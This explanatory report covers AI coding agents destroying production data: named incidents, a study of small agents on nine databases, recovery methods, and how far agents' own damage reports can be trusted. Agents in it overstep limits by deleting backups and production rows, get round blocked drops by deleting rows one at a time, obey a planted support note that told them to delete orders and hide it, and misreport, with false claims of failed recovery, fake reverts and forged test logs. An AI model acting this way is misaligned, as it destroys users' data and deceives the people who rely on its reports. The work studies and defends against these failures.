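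`TRUNCATE` empties a table in one step, and `CASCADE` also empties every table that refers to it, which in a typical app includes orders, sessions and messages. According to AI Incident Database's *Bruno Lemos*, the cleanup reached production because the project's test settings contained the address of the live database at Neon. Neon keeps a history of changes, which is what saved Jason Lemkin's contacts at SaaStr, so Lemos could probably restore the database to the moment before the cleanup if he noticed within the retention period.

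His case resembles Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the SaaStr deletion, in which a test run wiped a shared database. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, did no harm in its few sessions on that reconstruction.

OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports similar losses among several developers and notes that OpenAI had warned of the risk. Its summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for any single case. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television series weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The database mechanisms below would not have applied, because the agent deleted files.

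### Twenty-two mistakes on four databases

In the cases from SaaStr to the comparison site, recovery depended on copies kept by a platform, a hosting company or the user. Kaya and colleagues tested what the database software itself can undo without those copies. They registered their design and predictions on October 8, 2026, before the main runs.

In the first part of the study, Kaya and colleagues listed 22 mistakes, drawn partly from real incidents, and used scripts rather than a language model to run them on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB (a close relative of MySQL) and SQLite (a database stored in a single file). The mistakes included dropping a table, deleting or overwriting every row, a migration that fails halfway, and a cleanup meant for staging that runs in production. After each one, they tried to recover the data using the database's own features.

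| Database | Mistakes with permanent loss, no preparation | Mistakes with permanent loss, vendor's minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 15 of the 17 that apply | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 17 of the 21 that apply | 0 |
| MySQL and MariaDB, each | 18 of the 21 that apply | 0 |

Only four of the mistakes caused no permanent loss on PostgreSQL. Two changed only access rights, and the other two were a drop and a delete that the script then cancelled. None of the four databases can undo a finished deletion by default. Kaya and colleagues had predicted that at least 30% of the mistakes would end differently on different databases, but only 1 of 21 did.

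The minimum backup was a snapshot plus the change log for the first three databases, and a plain copy of the file for SQLite. The zeros in the last column show that the vendors' instructions work when someone follows them. They don't measure how much a real company would recover, because Kaya and colleagues took each backup just before the mistake, with no customers writing in between. SQLite has no change log, so a real site would lose everything written since the last copy.

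On MySQL and MariaDB, an extra administrator account survived the restore. If an agent creates an administrator account called `fix_admin` and then deletes a shop's orders, restoring the backup brings back the orders but leaves `fix_admin` with full rights. The backup contained only the application's databases, and MySQL keeps accounts in a separate system database. The PostgreSQL restore replaced all the server's data, including accounts, so it removed the extra administrator. Anyone who restores MySQL after an agent's mistake should therefore check the list of accounts by hand.

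### Small agents on nine databases

In the second part, Kaya and colleagues let language models work on nine databases. Each agent could run statements, list the tables and write a final report, and had up to 15 turns. The data was for an invented shop and had a production and a staging area.

The tasks contained hazards that the prompt didn't mention. One asked the agent to free disk space immediately, another to clean up staging, and a third to fix a nightly report that kept failing because of five orders with negative totals. Kaya and colleagues marked every fiftieth row as under legal hold. A trial counted as a permanent loss if the agent deleted or changed marked rows beyond what the task called for and the database couldn't restore them.

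The table shows the trials with permanent loss, first when the agent had the login from the vendor's quick-start guide, then when it had the vendor's restricted login. Each database had 432 trials per login.

| Database | Loss of any marked rows | Only the backup copy | Original rows | Original rows, restricted login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 0 | 17 | 15 |
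| MongoDB | 30 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 33 | 14 | 13 |
| Kafka | 49 | 35 | 14 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 9 | 48 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 38 | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 35 | 31 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | 40 | 27 | No user accounts |

The models were small. All but one had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the larger one uses only some of its parameters at a time. All ran in compressed form on one laptop. Kaya and colleagues treat them as a source of realistic mistakes and make no claim about commercial agents. The 432 trials are also weaker evidence than 432 independent trials would be, because they came from 12 tasks in three wordings each, and repeating a trial with a different random seed gave the same outcome 94% to 96% of the time. Small differences between two rows of the table therefore mean little.

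On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks, often because they sent SQL to systems that don't support it. This may partly explain MongoDB's low losses. But an agent that can't write a precise query on Valkey can still run `FLUSHALL`, which deletes everything. Losses varied about as much between models as between databases, ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials depending on the model.

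The main result covered only marked rows, so it left out some damage. In the task with the failing report, agents deleted unmarked production orders in 19 of 612 trials, which made the report work again.

### The backup beside the data

In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, agents destroyed only the backup copy, a table called `orders_backup`. Of these trials, 154 came from the task whose list of tables to keep left it out, and the other 61 came from the disk-space task, where a second copy of a large table is the most obvious thing to delete. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite, agents lost the marked rows in more than 80% of trials of the task with the list.

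Kaya and colleagues count these trials as losses because an operator relies on a backup, though someone could fairly object that the agents did what they were told and that a human assistant might have dropped the table too. Suppose an agent drops `orders_backup` on Monday. The shop runs normally until a bad migration drops `orders` on Thursday, and the owner then looks for the backup and finds it gone.

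A copy inside the same database has the same weakness as PocketOS's volume snapshots, because the agent's own login can delete it. It helps against a mistake in the original table, but not against an agent that also deletes the copy while cleaning up.

### What each database can undo

In the live tests, Cassandra and ClickHouse had some of the highest losses before recovery, at 62 and 68 trials. They had the lowest losses after recovery because they keep deleted tables for a while.

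Apache Cassandra, a database that spreads data over many machines, takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. This feature, `auto_snapshot`, is on by default, and an administrator can load the copy back. Restoring these snapshots undid 82 of the 83 Cassandra losses across both logins. The remaining loss came from an `UPDATE`, which overwrites rows without a snapshot. Snapshots take up disk space, so an agent that drops a table to free space may not free any. The agents in the experiment had no way to delete the snapshots, but an agent with command-line access to the server could.

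**ClickHouse**, a database for analysing large amounts of data, keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds (eight minutes), and the command `UNDROP TABLE` restores it within that time. If an agent dropped a table at 15:00, the employee in the online-shop example, who noticed at 16:30, would be far too late. Alexey Grigorev, who saw at once that his course site was down, might have been in time. Kaya and colleagues ran their recovery seconds after each mistake, so their figure for ClickHouse is about the best an owner could hope for. The eight minutes apply only to dropped tables. An agent that empties a table with `TRUNCATE`, which looks much the same to a user, leaves nothing to restore.

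**PostgreSQL and SQLite.** Both can drop a table inside a transaction, a group of statements that takes effect only when the program commits it. Take these three statements:

`BEGIN; DROP TABLE orders; ROLLBACK;`

On PostgreSQL and SQLite, `ROLLBACK` cancels a table drop made inside an open transaction. MySQL and MariaDB commit the open transaction before they carry out the drop, so `ROLLBACK` can't restore the table. This was the only mistake in the scripted tests whose outcome differed across the four databases. By default PostgreSQL commits each statement as soon as it finishes, so the drop can be cancelled only if the agent opened a transaction first. An agent that did so could drop the table, check what else broke, and then cancel the drop.

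| Database | What default settings can undo | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | Dropped and emptied tables | Deleted or changed rows |
| ClickHouse | Dropped tables, for 480 seconds | Emptied tables, deleted or changed rows |
| PostgreSQL, SQLite | Drops and deletes in a transaction that is still open | Anything committed |
| MySQL, MariaDB | Deletes in a transaction that is still open | Drops, and anything committed |
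| Valkey | In some cases, one emptied database, until the next automatic save | `FLUSHALL`, which also overwrites the saved copy |
| Kafka, MongoDB, OpenSearch | Nothing | Any deletion |

MySQL keeps a change log by default, while MariaDB keeps one only if an administrator turns it on. A real MySQL server whose whole history is still in the log could recover more than these tests suggest.

OpenSearch, a search engine, lets one wildcard command delete every index whose name matches. Elasticsearch, its close relative, has required exact names since version 8.0. In a further set of trials, Elasticsearch refused 14 wildcard deletions that OpenSearch would have allowed. In 12 of the 13 trials where this happened, the agents then deleted or emptied the same staging indices by name. Those deletions were part of the task, but they show that a refusal does little to stop an agent that has another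 way to do the same thing.

The Cassandra and ClickHouse results have one weakness. Kaya and colleagues had registered loss after recovery as their main measure, but the live tests didn't store a recovery attempt. After seeing the first results, they replayed the agent's statements to recreate each loss on these two databases, then ran the recovery. The replay matched the original damage in 193 of 194 cases, so the figures are probably sound.

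### Why least privilege still allowed deletes

Kaya and colleagues mostly followed each vendor's advice on least privilege when setting up the restricted login. The login generally couldn't drop or empty whole tables, but on seven of the eight databases it could still change and delete individual rows, because applications routinely need to do that, for example when a customer removes an address.

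A database login that is allowed to run `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 42` is also allowed to run `DELETE FROM orders`, which has nearly the same result as `TRUNCATE`. In 6 of 36 paired trials of the disk-space task on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the database blocked an agent's attempt to empty or drop a table, and the agent then deleted rows from that table.

Another large share of the losses came from prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads as data contains instructions. One support note told "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order, and on the SQL databases, agents that read the note followed it 35% to 48% of the time. On PostgreSQL, the note caused 11 of the 21 losses of original rows with the ordinary login and about as many with the restricted one, which didn't block ordinary row deletes.

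The restricted login removed the losses on Valkey and Kafka because it blocked the operations that caused them. On Valkey, an in-memory store, nearly all the losses came from flush commands, which the restricted login couldn't run. Kafka, which stores streams of messages, was the only system where the restricted login couldn't delete records at all. Kaya and colleagues chose the Kafka login's permissions themselves, since Kafka's documentation doesn't recommend a set for applications.

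On PostgreSQL, the restriction mainly protected the backup copy, since agents could no longer drop it. It did little measurable harm to ordinary work on the databases that the models could operate, except that it blocked schema changes someone had asked for.

A filter that rejects dangerous statements by their wording can stop some mistakes that a restricted login allows. In the scripted tests, the stricter of two such filters stopped half of the mass deletions and all of the mass updates, while the restricted login stopped a quarter of the deletions and none of the updates. These results overstate how well the filter works, because the same people wrote both the filter and the list of mistakes in the same week. Prisma 8 uses a similar rule to check for a `DELETE` without a condition, and an agent can satisfy it with a condition that matches every row, such as `WHERE id > 0`. Neither the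 filter nor the restricted login stopped a cleanup meant for staging that ran against production.

LibreDB Studio's developers ran the study. They make an open-source database tool and also sell a commercial product, so they have some interest in showing that configuration matters. They disclosed this interest when they registered the study, published all trial records, and reported that four of their seven predictions failed. They also sent the draft to every vendor and model provider, none of which reported a factual error. The study's technical limits are more serious. The team dropped a planned check of its scoring by human raters, and it tested only small databases on single machines, with no hosting company involved.

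### Keeping the writes made after the mistake

A minimum backup brings back the state before a mistake, and Kaya and colleagues' tests had no customers whose later work could get lost. A real shop has them. Copying a restored table back from a second server doesn't help when the agent's bad changes and the customers' good ones are in the same table:

| Time | What happens to the `orders` table | Keep? |
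|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | The database takes a snapshot | |
| 14:55 | Ana orders a lamp for $40 | Yes |
| 15:00 | An agent sets the total of every order to zero | No |
| 15:20 | Ben orders a chair for $90 | Yes |
| 15:40 | Ana changes her delivery address | Yes |

Restoring to 14:59 loses Ben's chair and Ana's new address, and so does copying the table from a second server. To keep both, the owner has to restore the snapshot and replay everything except the 15:00 change. MySQL's method of cutting the log around a statement is enough when there is only one to skip. If the agent made 300 changes over two hours among thousands of customer orders, someone has to work out which statements were the agent's.

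Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ANCORA*, built a system that does this for attacks on websites. It starts from a malicious web request that a person or a detection program has identified, and proceeds as follows:

1. Ancora marks the start and end of every web request in the operating system's log of program activity. This lets it pick out everything that the bad request did.
2. It finds which connection to the database the request used, and during which period.
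3. It looks up the statements that came through that connection in that period in the database's own log. These are the ones to leave out.
4. It restores a snapshot from before the attack.
5. It replays the logged changes in order and skips the bad ones.

The second step is the difficult one because a website keeps a small pool of open database connections that visitors' requests take turns using, so one connection carries the statements of many people. Identifying a request requires both the connection and the time.

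Ancora recovers files in a similar way. It follows every program that the bad request started, lists the files those programs changed, and restores them from a backup. For folders with users' data, it also replays the legitimate changes.

Peng and colleagues tested Ancora on 10 web applications with 20 known vulnerabilities and up to 150 simultaneous connections, and reported 99.9% recovery accuracy. In the worst case, the extra logging made the applications respond 19.8% more slowly. The replay ran at about 111 database operations a second, so replaying 400,000 changes made since the last snapshot would take about an hour.

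The method should also work for coding agents, though the tests don't cover them. Peng and colleagues consider attackers who come in through the website and exclude those who already have access to the internal network. An agent with the database password is closer to the second group. If the agent has its own login, finding its statements could be easy, since PostgreSQL can log the login beside each statement. The owner can then skip everything under that login. Agents on small projects often share the website's login, which makes their statements much harder to separate from the customers'.

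Replaying legitimate changes can also produce records that don't match what happened. Suppose the shop runs a job at 15:30 that marks every order with a total of zero as a free sample and ships it. Ana's lamp ships without payment. The replay leaves out the agent's change, so the lamp costs $40 again and the job doesn't mark her order as a free sample. The database now shows the order as unpaid and unshipped, although the lamp has already shipped. Kaya and colleagues saw a smaller version of this problem in their own replays, where statements that read the clock gave different values the second time.

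Ancora needs complete, intact logs. PostgreSQL records the text of every change only if the owner has switched that on beforehand. Peng and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't alter the logs, but an agent with administrator rights on the server might well be able to.

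## What agents and headlines said about the damage, and what the records showed

Logs like the ones Ancora reads can show exactly what an agent changed, but most of the people who lost data asked the agent first. Its answer affected what they tried next, and the press often repeated it.

### Four kinds of statement

| Kind of statement | Case | What the agent reported | What turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
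| Recovery is impossible | Replit, July 2025 | Rollback does not cover databases | Jason Lemkin's rollback restored the data |
| The operation succeeded | Gemini CLI, July 2025 | The files were in their new folder | The folder did not exist, and all but one of the moved files were lost |
| A prompt warning | Claude Code, September 2026 | "I broke something" | The developer's published figures agree |
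| A confession on request | PocketOS, April 2026 | A list of the rules it had broken | Logs could confirm parts of it, but not the reasons |

The Replit agent made a claim about a recovery system it could not see. PocketOS and Alexey Grigorev also recovered their data from copies that neither they nor their agents could see. An agent's statement that data is permanently lost is therefore weak evidence, and the provider is the right one to ask.

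Gemini CLI could have detected its mistake, since the missing folder was on the same disk, but it checked only the old folder. The September agent found the damage before the developer did and reported it unprompted. It could also count the files it was reporting on.

Agents also make such statements in less famous cases. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 problem reports that users had filed publicly on GitHub for 13 projects, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human readers confirmed 547 as safety failures. In 134 of the confirmed reports, an agent had permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation. In 86, the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. The agent forged evidence, such as a test log, in 53 and presented a flawed or unchecked solution with great confidence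 in 50. A report can count in more than one group. Al Hasan and Biswas call the group of 86 "deception", referring to the text an agent produced and making no claim about its intent.

### The PocketOS confession

After the PocketOS deletion, the founder asked the agent why it had done it. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published the reply and called it "the agent on the record, in writing". It opens with a rule in capital letters against guessing, which the agent admits to having broken. Its main claims differ in how far a log could confirm them:

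| The agent's claim | What could confirm it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| It had rules against guessing and against destructive commands | The project's rule files and Cursor's instructions | Crane says the rules match both |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The prompts in the session log | Crane agrees, but has not published the log |
| It did not read Railway's documentation or check whether environments shared the volume's ID | The list of pages it opened and requests it sent | Not published |
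| It assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | Nothing directly, though text it wrote before the request would help | Unconfirmed |
| It wanted to fix the credential mismatch | The log would show the order of events but not the motive | Crane gives the same reason |
| The deletion was irreversible | The provider's backups | Railway restored the data |

The agent overstates its guilt in one respect. It writes that it violated every principle it had been given, but the rule it quotes at length forbids destructive Git commands, such as a forced push, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command. The agent sensibly argues that the rule extends to the deletion because deleting a volume is worse, but a reader could easily think it had literally broken the rule.

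The reply as Crane quotes it also doesn't mention the API token that made the deletion possible, or how the agent came to search for one in an unrelated file. Anyone who relied on it alone would conclude that the agent should have read the documentation, and might leave the token where it was.

Still, the confession can suggest what to investigate. Its remark about the volume's ID raises the question of whether staging and production shared the volume. The remark isn't a claim that they did, but Railway's records could answer the question.

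### Why a fluent explanation doesn't establish the cause

When Crane asked his question, the model wrote a reply that fitted the conversation so far, which would have included its instructions, the task, the commands and their results. That conversation could look the same whether the agent had wrongly assumed that the deletion would stop at staging or had copied the volume's ID from a file without considering which environment it belonged to. The agent would probably say "I guessed" in both cases, so that answer can't show which one happened.

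What an agent writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence than what it writes afterward, because it cannot yet fit its account to the damage. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol read 164 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash had caused harm in their rebuilt incidents. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool result that showed the hazard, but it never named the hazard before acting. In 15 sessions, it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. This fits the PocketOS agent's admission that it did not check. However, Wang and colleagues relied on their reruns, not on the agents' explanations, to find the cause.

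An agent may also have lost part of the conversation it is explaining, because coding tools shorten long conversations to fit the model's limit. Wang and colleagues list a case in which the assistant OpenClaw lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions when the conversation was shortened, and then deleted more than 200 emails. If the user had asked why, OpenClaw could not have cited the missing instruction.

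### Whether the agent should do the repair

Vanlightly argues that agents are unreliable at repairing their own damage, because the failure that caused the damage also affects the repair. He calls this failure "mental model drift", in which the agent's record of what it has done no longer matches the real system and the agent doesn't notice. When Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini to put his files back, it was still working from a record that wrongly included the new folder.

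Vanlightly would therefore build the means of repair outside the agent, before anything goes wrong. His examples are journals that record each operation before a program applies it, storage that keeps every version, logs that programs can only add to, and read-only backups. He also wants the logs to be good enough for a person to make the repair from them.

One of the GitHub issues supports him. In September 2025 a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service without changing any existing code. According to the developer's report, which Al Hasan and Biswas quote, the agent changed a configuration file and the service failed to start. The agent then said that it had reverted the change and that Git showed no differences, but the change was still there. The false claim was arguably worse than no repair, since it gave the developer a reason to stop looking at that file.

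An agent that has caused damage can sometimes assess it correctly. The agents in the September 2026, Supabase and Grigorev cases reported the loss correctly, the first two without being asked. Google's Antigravity gave sound advice about the emptied drive but a wrong explanation of the deletion.

No agent in these cases is known to have restored the data itself. The honest reports therefore weaken Vanlightly's claim about drift but not his advice. An agent that checks the real state can give its user a useful warning, and the user can then stop before further writes make recovery harder. Restoring the data still requires a copy that the agent did not damage. AgentRewind divides the work this way, with the software restoring the files and the agent only choosing the point to return to.

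### How often the reports were wrong in tests

Kaya and colleagues measured this for small models working on databases. They recorded the state of each database before and after every trial, then checked whether the agent's final report mentioned the change. Of the 739 trials with damage in their main set:

- 123 ended without any report, 122 of them because the agent had used up its 15 turns.
- 26 ended with a report that missed or denied the change, about 4% of the 616 reports that agents wrote.
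- Together, these 149 trials (20%) left the user without a usable account.

An automatic check flagged 49 reports as false, but when Kaya and colleagues read them, 23 proved accurate. One named the table that the agent had dropped and correctly said that another was untouched. The researchers did not review the reports that had passed. The check accepted any report that contained the name of the changed object, so a report could mention `orders` and still misdescribe what had happened to it. The 20% and the 4% are therefore minimum figures for these trials.

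Commercial agents usually have more than 15 turns, so missing reports may be rarer in practice. But a real session can also end early, for instance when the user closes the window or reaches a usage limit.

Wang and colleagues found much higher rates of misleading reports. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. The type of mistake probably explains much of the difference. Many agents in the database study deleted a table on purpose, to free space or tidy up, so they had a reason to mention it. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the agent wiped the table by running tests. If it did not detect this, it would naturally report that the search worked and the tests had passed.

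An agent may also leave something out because the data it reads contains an instruction to do so. The support note that Kaya and colleagues planted also included an instruction not to mention the orders the agents deleted.

### Records that can settle what happened

Kaya and colleagues advise against using the agent's report to decide what to restore. Four kinds of record are more reliable, though each has gaps:

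| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Session log with the agent's commands | Each command in order, and what the agent wrote before it | What a script or command did once it was running |
| Database log | Statements that changed data, if the owner has switched this on | Deletion of the server or disk, and who ran a statement if logins are shared |
| Cloud provider's log | Requests to delete servers, disks and snapshots | Changes to rows inside a database |
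| Comparison with a saved copy | Every difference between the copy and the live system | Who made each change, and anything missing from the copy |

The command history alone can be misleading. In the Supabase case, it would show `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds harmless, while a database log could show that the tables were removed. In the September case, it would show one Python script but none of the 48,218 deletions, unless the script printed them.

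A report can also match the row count and still be wrong. Suppose an agent reports that it deleted 600 test orders from an online shop's database. The table had 40,000 rows before and has 39,400 now, so the report seems correct. The owner restores last night's snapshot on a second server, compares the tables order by order, and finds that 45 of the deleted orders came from real customers and 45 test orders are still there. The comparison also lists every order that customers placed or changed since the snapshot, so the owner needs the database log to separate those from the agent's changes.

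A comparison only finds damage to the data it covers. Kaya and colleagues found the deleted unmarked orders only by reading the transcripts.

Records also matter to people who weren't there. Leung and colleagues, who write about insurance, want them to let an outsider establish what happened without relying on the memory or story of the company that lost the data. The records should answer five questions:

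1. What state was the system in, including the model and its settings?
2. What inputs and context shaped its behaviour?
3. What controls and permissions applied?
4. What did it produce or do?
5. How did that cause the loss?

Outsiders can answer the last three questions fairly well from the public record of the PocketOS case, because Crane and Railway agree about the token, the request and its effect. The first two remain open because, without the session log, outsiders can't tell whether the agent was in Plan Mode or what it had read before it sent the request. Some of these records may exist only at the companies that supply the model or the coding tool. Leung and colleagues therefore recommend contracts that require suppliers to keep the records and hand them over after a loss.

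### The Swedish television season

In October 2026 many headlines blamed an AI agent for the loss of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, had reported that the production company Mastiff gave an agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the finished edit. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027.

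TV4's explanation changed as the story developed, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*:

1. A spokesman said that a technical fault had removed the edited material. TV4 said it knew nothing about an AI agent.
2. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted on its own. She added that most production companies use AI, and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup.
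3. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI".

TV4's newsroom repeated the AI account before Lindqvist denied it, according to *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, a Romanian report from Observator News that cites Euronews.

News coverage did not always match TV4's findings. Tom's Hardware reports TV4's finding of human error in the article, but its headline blames an agent and uses "reportedly" only in the first half. VICE's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* poses the question in its headline but states in the text that an agent deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* is more careful and notes that TV4 had confirmed only a technical breakdown.

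TV4's denial is better sourced than the original claim because it comes from named people and an investigation, but it isn't conclusive. TV4 has kept the details of the investigation private, and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. "Human factor" could also describe a person who ran a careless command through an AI tool or gave an agent too much access. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* treats the role of AI as disputed. A server log showing which account deleted the files would help settle the question, but nobody has published one.

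The accounts agree that the edit couldn't be restored because the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can put the season together again, which Aftonbladet's source estimated would take several hundred days of work.

### Checking 253 reports against their sources

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of agent incidents from 2025 and 2026, and they count the television story as one of two that each conflicted with the source found for it. A language model checked each report against the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own account, a vendor's confirmation or the victim's post. It confirmed 168 reports as they stood and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Another 7 remained unconfirmed.

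Almost a third of the records needed correcting, but the basic event was rarely misreported. Coverage of SaaStr and PocketOS fits this pattern, with dates off by a day and a recovered database described as permanently lost.

Confirmation here means only that a record matches its source. If the source is a founder's post quoting the agent, an accurate record will repeat the agent's explanation, whether or not it is true. The Replit agent's "panic" could pass this check because Lemkin did publish those messages. The models that did the checking can also make mistakes, although Wang and colleagues sent a case to a person when no model could confirm a source.

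Reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. Wang and colleagues note that reports seldom include the model's version, its instructions, the earlier conversation or the output the agent saw just before the harmful step.

### What incident registries can show about frequency

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events. Kumar and colleagues included an event only if they could open a source and quote the words that supported it, and they merged 115 duplicates so that a widely reported deletion counts once. They note that a registry can show that a type of failure happens and how, but not how often.

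The catalogue contains 92 safety failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm, and 199 responsibly reported vulnerabilities, 2 of which did. Overall, 184 of the 487 events (38%) involved real harm. If Kumar and colleagues had found twice as many vulnerability reports of the same kind, the share would have dropped to 27% even if agents behaved the same way.

The share of events involving real harm also depends on which publishers are included. It is 24% among the 336 events in which a generative system itself acted, but 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

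Trends are just as hard to read. Wang and colleagues count 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, almost six times as many. The number of incidents per session fell if people used agents ten times as much in 2026, but rose sharply if use only doubled. Press interest may also have brought more cases to light. Aviation has the same difficulty. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA's voluntary reporting system comes with a warning that its reports can't give total frequencies or a stable trend.

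The GitHub study has no count of ordinary sessions either, so it can't show how often sessions end in a deletion. Its 134 destructive operations are about a quarter of its confirmed failures. More than 65% of its incidents arose during bug fixing and setup or configuration, which may be because those tasks are riskier or because people often give them to agents.

Registries probably also miss the mildest losses and those that users haven't noticed. A user who restores a file from the online trash folder within a minute has little reason to report the deletion. This affects any estimate of how often data is recovered, because easy recoveries rarely make the news.

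Registries are more useful for judging whether safety tests cover the failures that occur. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. An attacker triggers the harm in every case, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database while cleaning up.

Hosting companies could estimate the rate better because they can count both ordinary requests and mistakes. Railway, for example, could publish how many volumes its customers delete through the API and how many of those deletions they cancel within 48 hours. It would still have to identify which requests came from agents, since an agent using its owner's token looks much like any other program.
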